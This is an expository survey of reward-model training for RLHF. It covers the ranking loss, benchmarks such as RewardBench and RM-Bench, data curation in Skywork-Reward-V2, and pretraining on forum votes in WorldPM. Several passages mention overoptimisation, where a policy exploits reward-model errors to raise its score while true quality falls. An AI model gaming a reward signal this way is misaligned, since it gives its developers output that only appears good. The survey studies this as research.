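# Whether Reward Models Need Pretraining-Style Objectives as Preference Data Grows

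## How reward models are trained and what the question asks

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers train it on recorded preferences, usually from people who saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its template dates from 2020 work on summarising text by Stiennon and colleagues, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes that template as still current: collect preferences, fit a reward model, and optimise a language model against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT added a round of supervised fine-tuning before these steps.

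Some tasks don't need a reward model because a simple rule can check the answer, as with maths problems that have a known result or code that has unit tests. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules are hard to design for open-ended work like writing and translation, where developers still depend on learned scores.

Preference datasets now run to tens of millions of comparisons, and researchers disagree about how to use them. Some think the standard training loss is adequate and most of the gains will come from better data. Others want reward models to have a training stage like language model pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large body of text without purpose-made labels.

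### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. The label may come from a paid annotator, votes on a website or another language model acting as judge. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on such judges.

Once the reward model fits the labels, it can be used to train a language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. One common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each answer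 is therefore judged only relative to the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

Best-of-n uses the same scores with less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user keeps the top one. A larger n makes it more likely that some candidate is correct, but also that one scores highly because of a mistake in the reward model. Both methods can therefore run into overoptimisation, where raising the score further lowers true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far optimisation can go with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

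### The ranking loss

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. The ranking loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference:

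loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The margin is 1.0, the preference probability is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the margin would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

Training pushes the margin up in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the example and falls to about 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with confidence therefore changes the model very little, although the loss never reaches zero and training can always increase the margin a bit more.

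The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Adding 10 to both scores in the example changes neither. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. This doesn't affect best-of-n or GRPO, because both compare only answers to the same prompt.

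Two architectures are in use. A discriminative reward model is a language model whose output layer, which normally predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), is replaced by a linear layer that outputs a single number. It scores one answer at a time, and the ranking loss compares the two scores. A generative reward model keeps the output layer and gives its judgment as text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes an instruction, the prompt and both answers as one string, then predicts "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. Some generative models write out their reasoning before giving a judgment.

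A generative reward model compares two answers, so scoring a single answer takes an extra step. Wang and colleagues have the language model produce a reference answer, which the reward model compares with the new one. They run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because such models tend to favour an answer based on its position. The score is the average, across both runs, of the probability that the new answer is preferred.

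The two architectures have similar training objectives. If a generative model can output only "A" or "B", with raw scores Z_A and Z_B, the probability of "A" is e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B)), which equals σ(Z_A − Z_B). Training the model to predict the right letter thus minimises a ranking loss on Z_A and Z_B. The architectures differ in how they compute the two scores, because a generative model processes both answers together before it produces either score.

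### What more comparisons supply

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who were among the first to try a pretraining stage for preference models, had only about 5,000 human comparisons for fine-tuning in 2021. By 2025, the WorldPM team fine-tuned on human preference sets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs, after pretraining on 15 million pairs built from votes on a public forum. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a seed set of 80,000 pairs, gathered 40 million and kept 26 million. Careful human annotation did not grow nearly as fast. The largest sets rely on votes that people cast for other reasons and on automatic labelling and filtering.

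Each added pair provides little supervision for the amount of text it contains. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. A language model trained on a 500-token answer gets 500 separate prediction targets, each a choice among tens of thousands of possible tokens. That is about the average length of the detailed plain-text maths answers in one benchmark discussed below. A set of 26 million pairs with answers of that length would contain 26 billion tokens of text and 26 million labels, which would fit into a file of just over three megabytes. The label also does not record why one answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this "causal sparsity of supervision", meaning that the training objective models the verdict without the qualities that decided it, or their relative weight.

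Pretraining objectives are attractive because next-token prediction turned ordinary text into a nearly unlimited supply of training targets, and language models improved predictably with scale. Dou and colleagues argue by analogy that reward models need their own general objective that does not presuppose any particular standard of quality.

The number of targets proves nothing by itself, because reward models start from language models that have already been trained on trillions of next-token targets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a reward model starts as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, gains a linear layer on top, and trains with the ranking loss for a single pass over human preference data. Longer training did not improve that model, though a second pass did help in other experiments. Such a model needs to learn much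 less from the preference labels than the count of bits suggests. It has to learn only which of the features it can already compute should raise the score, not what a proof or an apology is.

The count also gives every target equal weight, regardless of how useful it is. Most of the 500 tokens in an answer follow from grammar or from the tokens before them, and predicting them well gives little information about whether the answer is better than its rival. One well-chosen comparison may improve a reward model more than a page of text.

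Wang and colleagues argue in GRAM, however, that ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning do not teach a language model how a prompt relates to the range of possible answers, and that the model must still adapt to this task before it can judge answers. Experiments can test whether this adaptation needs a separate training stage or happens anyway while the model trains on labelled pairs. This requires comparing two reward models with the same pretrained starting point and the same labelled pairs, only one of which has gone through the extra stage.

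### Four meanings of "pretraining-style"

Researchers apply the word "pretraining" to reward models in at least four ways, which have less in common than the shared name implies.

**Ranking on existing human votes** trains the reward model first on a large set of comparisons that people made for some other purpose, such as upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and then on a smaller set of purpose-made labels. Both stages use the ranking loss, and every label still comes from human judgement. The method resembles pretraining in the order of its stages and the size of the first. WorldPM is an example.

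Some reward models learn to rank from comparisons in which a mechanical rule, rather than anyone's judgement, decides which answer counts as preferred. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web text into openings and continuations and trained a reward model to score the true continuation of an opening above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without paying for labels. Dou and colleagues use answers from a pool of different language models. Their reward model is given one answer as a reference and learns to score a second answer from the same model above an answer from a different model, regardless of which is better. Li and colleagues apply the idea to images by training a reward model to score a web caption above an altered copy in which, for example,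 a red fence has become a blue one. All three groups keep a form of the ranking loss and change only where the comparisons come from.

Reward models can be trained with a language-modelling loss before the ranking loss or alongside it. In GRAM's first stage, the model learns to write both answers of a pair, given the prompt, without using the preference labels. It then trains on labelled pairs in a second stage. Other researchers use the two losses together, so the model keeps learning to predict the tokens of answers while it learns to rank them. The language-modelling loss may then work mainly as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting the training labels too closely.

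A generative reward model gives its verdict by predicting a token, so it uses the same kind of loss as a pretrained language model. But if the verdict is a single letter, "A" or "B", the loss applies only to that letter, and each comparison still supplies one binary label. A model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict generates many more tokens, but preference data alone contain no correct reasoning for it to copy.

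The argument from 500 targets directly supports only the language-modelling loss. Vote data and mechanically made comparisons still give one binary outcome per comparison, but they can supply far more comparisons. Generating a verdict may help because the model keeps its original output layer or reads both answers together, though neither adds supervision.

Whether reward models need pretraining-style objectives therefore depends on the objective, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A large gain from training on forum votes, for example, could support either side of the dispute, since it would show both that a separate first stage helps and that the ordinary ranking loss keeps producing better models with more data. *GRAM-R²* (2025) sensibly treats pretraining on unlabelled data and collecting larger preference sets as separate lines of work, but forum votes don't fit clearly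 into either.

### How researchers test reward models

Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. In an in-distribution test, the pairs resemble the training data, typically because they come from the same collection. Out-of-distribution tests use pairs with different kinds of prompts, different sources of answers or different standards of judgement. A policy trained with the reward model soon produces answers unlike any in the preference data, so out-of-distribution accuracy is normally a better guide to how the reward model will perform in use.

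Which method performs better can depend on the test data. In a preliminary experiment for GRAM, Wang and colleagues trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset. The discriminative model did better on 1,000 test pairs from that dataset, while the generative model did better on 3,000 pairs from a benchmark that neither had trained on.

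Fan and colleagues use "in-distribution" to refer to subject matter. They count the maths portion of a benchmark as in-distribution for a model trained on mathematical web text, even though web continuations look nothing like a chat model's answers to a question. By the stricter definition above, every part of that benchmark is out-of-distribution for their model.

Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models. They draw n answers to each of a set of problems with known solutions, select the answer the reward model scores highest, and plot the accuracy of the selected answers against n. A good reward model's curve rises towards the accuracy that perfect selection would give, and a curve that rises and then falls is a sign of overoptimisation.

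Four public benchmarks supply most of the figures in this field. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, here called RewardBench 1, in 2024. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of the same name, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench 1.

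| Benchmark | What it measures | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 1 | Choice of the better of two answers in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning (2,985 prompts) | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Choice of the one correct answer among four, mostly on unpublished human prompts (1,865 prompts in six domains) | 25% in five domains |
| RM-Bench | Detection of subtle errors when length and formatting may favour the wrong answer | 50% |
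| PPE, human preference | Agreement with 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chat models | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | Recognition of correct answers among 32 samples from one model (2,555 prompts) | 50% on pairs |

The sixth domain of RewardBench 2, called ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without large gaps among the right ones. When RewardBench 2 appeared, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench 1, partly because a right answer had to outscore three wrong answers instead of one.

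In one RM-Bench example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one word wrong, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". By the formula above, the probability of preferring the correct answer was barely more than 0.50. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer. RM-Bench therefore includes each right and wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every combination. Its "hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In 2024 a leading reward model got 46.6% of these right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

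RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE take many of their questions from published tests that developers also use on language models, so some may have appeared in the pretraining data of a reward model's underlying network. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished queries from real users, so it is the safest of these accuracy tests for comparing methods trained on different amounts of text.

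## The case for more and better preference data

On one view, the ranking loss works well enough and the data limit reward models. Public preference datasets cover a narrow range of tasks, contain many labels generated by language models, and receive little checking. Training on better pairs with the same loss would produce a better reward model. The fullest case for this view is Skywork-Reward-V2, for which Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI changed the data but kept the objective the same.

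### Why attention turned to the data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the company's first reward models, trained on about 80,000 preference pairs selected from about 378,000 public ones. Meta had used roughly 2.9 million pairs for the reward models behind Llama 2. The larger Skywork model, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, still took first place on RewardBench 1. The team also tried several alternatives to the plain ranking loss, but the plain version performed best, though by small margins.

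Progress then slowed. By 2025, 16 of the 20 leading models on RewardBench 1 derived from that release or used very similar training data, and gains on the benchmark often did not carry over to newer ones. Several groups had changed the loss or the architecture of the Gemma-2-27B model. Liu and colleagues compared these variants with the original on seven benchmarks, and every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score. The original averaged 71.2, compared with 71.0 for LDL-Reward and 65.0 for QRM.

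They add that the finding covers one model series and does not extend to all modifications. The finding is also weaker than it first looks, because LDL-Reward trails by only 0.2 points and is ahead on three of the seven benchmarks. The comparison uses finished models from different projects, so they may differ in more than the loss. It also tests ways of fitting labelled pairs, so it bears only indirectly on whether a separate pretraining stage would help.

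### How the 26 million pairs came about

The starting pool of 40 million pairs came from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or an answer that a language model wrote. The team removed duplicates and any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

In the first stage, people and language models together worked through about one million pairs. Language models first wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Annotators checked the notes and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could ask a language model to run code, but the final decision was theirs. The pairs they verified make up the gold set. The stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

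1. The team trains a reward model with the ranking loss on pairs labelled by language models, called the silver set, and keeps the version that agrees best with the gold set.
2. The team runs this reward model on the gold pairs and retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A gold pair that the model ranks wrongly brings in eight new pairs. One that it ranks correctly with probability p brings in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brings in four and 0.95 brings in one.
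3. Language models label the new pairs. Their prompt contains up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts, and the team combines repeated answers from several models into one label.

The second stage automatically filtered the rest of the pairs using two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with the model trained on verified pairs and with either the other model or the language-model judges. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained. For one experimental model, the team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back.

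People who checked samples of the automatic decisions agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. For a filter made from two of the 2024 Skywork models, agreement was only 71% and 60%. The final set is cleaner than its sources, but the checkers still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels they reviewed.

Humans labeled only a small share of the data. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues give only an upper bound of 500,000 verified pairs, which would still be less than 2% of the 26 million.

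### Results on seven benchmarks

The team trained seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs, and an eighth on those pairs plus the reversed ones. All eight used only the ranking loss. The team evaluated them on RewardBench 1 and 2, RM-Bench, both parts of PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world task, with labels derived from GPT-4 ratings, and JudgeBench takes pairs from difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tests.

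| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human preference | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 70.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 61.3 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
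| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 79.8 | 88.6 |

The best evidence for the data view is a comparison of the two Skywork models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Both use the plain ranking loss, but the newer model averages 15.7 points higher. It gets 86.5% right on the hard part of RM-Bench. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model also has a higher average than INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model, which is about 40 times its size. The newer 8B model still trailed OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench, scoring 80.0 to o3-mini's 86.2 at its high setting.

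The starting network also matters a great deal. Trained on the same curated pairs, four networks of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 75.4 (Qwen2.5-7B), 79.3 (Qwen3-8B), 82.8 (Gemma-2-9B) and 85.8 (Llama-3.1-8B). What they had learned before preference training made a difference of up to ten points. This fits the idea that earlier training shapes a reward model, but here the earlier training was ordinary language-model training.

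Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with an additional pretraining stage before training on the same 26 million pairs, so their results can't show whether such a stage would have helped.

### Quantity and curation

To separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of better ones, the team repeated the eight rounds, treating the same incoming data in different ways. These runs used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The figures are average benchmark scores.

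| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the seed set. In a separate test, combining existing public datasets did not help either. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4, and all of them combined gave 68.9.

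More data did help once the pairs were curated. The finished 8B model averages 86.1, excluding RewardBench 2, which did not exist when the team ran these tests. If the runs are comparable, the first million filtered pairs added about eight points over eight rounds and the next 25 million added about seven, so each later pair contributed far less. The team also reports that 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the early dataset, were enough to overtake INF-ORM, but that result comes from a checkpoint early in a longer training run. The team did not train a separate model to completion on a set of that size.

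In the first round, human curation raised the score by 2.3 points over the seed model. Filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar gold examples improved on their unaided labels by 0.9 points.

The team then varied how the annotators worked. The seed model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the notes on each pair, and by 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Before this test, models trained on the three subsets it used had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise.

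This last result matters because the least effective condition is close to the usual way of collecting human preferences. Most of the benefit came from checking which answer was right. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, and language models classified about three quarters of the dataset as objective. Several of the benchmarks also test correctness, so better checking should help there.

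### Whose judgement the labels carry

Skywork-Reward-V2 is therefore strong evidence for curation but rather weak evidence about human data, because people verified only a small fraction of the pairs. The other labels came from language models or from older public datasets, which were often labelled automatically. Models trained on the gold set filtered these pairs. Even in the 2024 set of 80,000 pairs, people had labelled only about 14,000, and GPT-4 or an earlier reward model had labelled the rest.

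One can also read the result as distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the judgments of larger ones. When Liu and colleagues combined all the language models from their annotation system into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8B reward model's 85.8. The combined judge did better on PPE correctness and JudgeBench and worse on most of the others. The experimental model with reversed pairs averaged 88.6, so training did more than copy the judges. But a critic could fairly say that the labels on the 26 million pairs transfer knowledge from large language models' pretraining to a small reward model.

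The human examples still improved results beyond what the language models achieved alone. After eight rounds, filtering with human guidance was 4.8 points ahead of filtering without it, and 8.5 points ahead when both methods also reversed wrong labels. The team could not afford to run the latest reasoning models at scale, and suggests that newer language models might close this gap.

Other developers have focused on the data while keeping the dataset small. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on only 82,000 pairs, a mixture of public human annotations and synthetic comparisons. In the synthetic pairs, a stronger language model wrote a deliberately bad answer and a weaker one wrote a good answer, so a reward model can't rank them correctly just by recognising the more capable writer.

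### Tests by other groups

A year after its release, the Llama-based 8B model still did well on the standard benchmarks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that it led RewardBench 2 in March 2026. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed its average across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench as 85.6, compared with 77.2 for a 32B reasoning reward model.

Results are less impressive on tests built on other principles. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best pairwise accuracy of the 24 configurations tested, at 70.0%. The Llama version scored 68.0%.

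The 2024 Skywork model on Llama-3.1-8B got 64.7% on the same test, so the new data raised the score by only 3.3 points, compared with 15.7 on the seven benchmarks. Much of what the models learned from the larger dataset seems to concern correctness and resistance to misleading style. They improved less at matching an answer to what a particular user wants. Language models generated the prompts and answers in RMGAP, though people inspected a fifth of the items.

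Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tested ten reward models in pairs. For each pair, they selected the ten comparisons on which the two models differed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which answer was better. The Llama-based V2 model came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its comparisons. Its 2024 predecessor agreed on 44.1%, and the 2024 model based on Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%.

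Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate the newer model's robustness. Their result is based on 90 comparisons per model, judged by a single language model, and it is a poor estimate of ordinary accuracy because they selected extreme cases. It is still a warning, because a policy in training can exploit rare, large errors that barely affect an average.

### Feedback from ordinary conversations

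Another way to get more human preference data is to use what people already tell chatbots. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. When a user replies "that's wrong, the date is 1987", the reply is a free judgement on the previous answer.

Such judgements are scarce and mostly negative. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, since a user who asks for more is probably engaged. They also recovered about 12,300 more positive cases from neutral messages that came close to positive ones on the same topic. After dropping the remaining neutral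 messages, they had 186,000 answers graded from 1 to 4.

Because each grade belongs to a single answer, there are no pairs for the ranking loss to compare. Peng and colleagues use ordinal regression instead. The model estimates three probabilities, that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This number is an expected grade, so unlike a ranking score, it can be compared across prompts. The resulting model separated well-received from badly received answers across different conversations better than conventional reward models did, although the test labels came from the same kind of automatic classification as the training labels.

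The 8B version, trained on 186,000 graded answers, scored 86.0 on RewardBench 1 and 69.7 on the hard part of RM-Bench. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which starts from the same network but was trained on 26 million curated comparisons, scored 93.7 and 70.1. The first model nearly matched Skywork's on the hard pairs but did clearly worse on the human votes in PPE, with 62.5 against 70.6. The two projects differ in both data and loss, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

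Some of the experiments isolate features of the data. Larger training sets generally gave better models, and of two sets of equal size, the one drawn from ten times as many users gave the better model. A small number of errors could also do great damage. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 such cases. Without the correction, the 4B model's accuracy on pairs where refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

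More conversations would not remove all of these problems. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two general obstacles. A missing reaction can't be treated as a negative label, because a satisfied user may leave without responding, and some kinds of answer draw reactions more often than others. The 17 to 1 ratio of negative to positive messages in WildChat suggests that the second obstacle is serious there. A developer with millions of users could collect far more than 186,000 grades, but those grades would overrepresent the answers that people complain about.

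## Pretraining on votes from public forums

Visitors to question-and-answer sites also judge answers for free. They vote on several answers to the same question, so their votes, unlike feedback in chatbot conversations, can be converted directly into pairs for the ranking loss. Pretraining on these votes is a middle position, because it keeps the ordinary loss but adds a separate first stage.

### Preference model pretraining in 2021

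The idea goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell and colleagues found that models trained to rank answers did much better than models trained to imitate good ones. Human rankings were expensive, so to reduce the number needed, they added a stage called preference model pretraining between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. It used about 8.3 million pairs of texts: 5.8 million from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites; 1.1 million from the discussion site Reddit; and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where an edit that other editors reversed counts as worse than the text they restored.

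The experiments compared two ways of presenting the pairs. In ranked training, the standard method, the model learns to score the better answer above the worse one. In binary training, each pair becomes two new pairs, one for each answer. The model learns to score the better answer higher with the tag "GOOD" than with "BAD", and the worse answer higher with "BAD", so it never compares the two answers directly. Binary pretraining gave results about 5% better than ranked pretraining after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and about 2% better after 5,000. One plausible reason is that ranked pretraining teaches the model the tastes of forum users, which the fine-tuning labels may then contradict.

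The extra stage helped models learn more from the same small number of fine-tuning pairs, mainly when they had more than about a billion parameters. This benefit also depended on a language-modelling loss, which Askell and colleagues added so that the model kept learning to predict text while it learned to score it. Models that went through the stage with only the ranking loss typically did worse after fine-tuning than models that skipped it. The 2021 method therefore combined two of the meanings of "pretraining-style" described earlier.

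### How votes become pairs

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University studied whether a reward model keeps improving as the number of votes grows, a question the earlier work had left open.

On StackExchange, an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. Any two answers to the same question can form a pair if their scores differ. Most questions yield no pairs because they have only one answer.

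One question in the training data is whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. One answer, with 16 upvotes, is no, and gives a counterexample that jumps at the square root of 2. Another, with 6 upvotes, is yes, under a stated condition. Other pairs are much closer. Two answers about finding freelance work as a web developer both give sensible advice, and one has 11 upvotes to the other's 8. A gap that small could easily reflect which answer people saw first.

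To test whether such close calls harm training, the team grouped pairs by vote gap and trained on each group separately. Pairs with a gap of one or two votes gave 79.9% accuracy on RewardBench 1, and the groups with wider gaps gave 84.2% to 85.5%. The order was reversed on RM-Bench, where the smallest gaps gave 75.2% and the largest gave 71.1%. The team concluded that the gap hardly matters and kept all the pairs. That seems fair on average, although a difference of about five points on RewardBench 1 is not trivial.

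### Why StackExchange

To choose a source, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites: StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, a general question-and-answer site. They compared the results with ArmoRM, an open reward model of similar size. They also changed the rules of some benchmarks, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with published scores.

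| Training data | RewardBench 1 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, correctness | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| StackExchange, maths only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM, for reference | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 60.2 |

Models trained on StackExchange votes did better on every test than models trained on votes from the other two forums. The model trained only on StackExchange's maths questions did about as well as the one trained on the whole network, even on votes about general chat. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences transfer across subjects. The result also fits a more modest explanation, that StackExchange users reward answers that are correct, relevant and careful, and that these qualities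 matter in any subject.

The team expected forum votes to be noisy, so they dropped every pair in which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This raised RewardBench 1 accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with StackExchange data. The team attributes the smaller gain to StackExchange's stricter quality control. Its moderators and voters had already done much of the curation, which may also explain why raw votes worked here when uncurated pairs did so little for Skywork-Reward-V2.

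The team also trained models only on pairs that the filter would have discarded. These models scored 15.8% to 20.3% on RewardBench 1, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that the discarded votes express real preferences and should stay in the data, but random votes would have produced much the same scores. The filter discards exactly the pairs whose votes contradict its own rankings, so a model trained on them learns those rankings in reverse, whatever the voters meant. A better reason to keep the votes is that filtering StackExchange brought little improvement and would have pulled the new model towards the old one's rankings.

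### Training on 15 million pairs

StackExchange yielded about 15 million pairs, containing roughly 30 billion tokens. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs for one pass, using the ranking loss and batches of about 10,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues say their method follows the binary approach from 2021, but they add no language-modelling loss and pair higher-voted answers with lower-voted ones, which Askell and colleagues called ranked training. The method improved most scores after fine-tuning on purpose-made sets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs, although the 2021 results suggested it would transfer badly. The two projects used different base models, amounts of data and tests, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

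Each doubling of the number of pairs lowered the training loss by about the same amount. Then, at around 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's loss dropped suddenly and its gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model, briefly spiked. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and thinks the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The pairs were all new to the model, so it can't simply have memorised repeated examples.

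This is an interesting observation but weak evidence. The team shows the drop in only one run of one model and reports no matching jump on the benchmarks. An unusual stretch of training data might produce a similar curve. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help test that explanation.

In a smaller experiment, the 7B model did better with larger batches, up to 40,000 pairs each, which the team attributes to more accurate estimates of the loss. However, every run lasted 256 steps, so the run with the largest batches saw about 10.2 million pairs and the run with the smallest saw only 640,000. The improvement may come from the extra pairs rather than the batch size.

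### Three patterns on the benchmarks

The team tracked the ranking loss on 12 test sets during training. In some cases it fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Language models improve in a similar way during pretraining, and this similarity is the main argument for treating forum votes as pretraining data.

| Type of test | What the reward model has to judge | Effect of more votes |
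|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Answers with inserted factual errors, and well-written answers that are irrelevant or incomplete | Loss falls as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Maths, code, specialist knowledge and precise instructions | No improvement at 1.5B, weak improvement on two sets at 7B, consistent improvement at 72B |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Which answer Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | No improvement at any size |

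The adversarial result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to use the model in training, because policies tend to exploit reward models that favor answers that sound good but are wrong or beside the point. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may have such weaknesses because they see too little data. The forum pairs contain no deliberately planted errors, so the improvement on adversarial examples is transfer.

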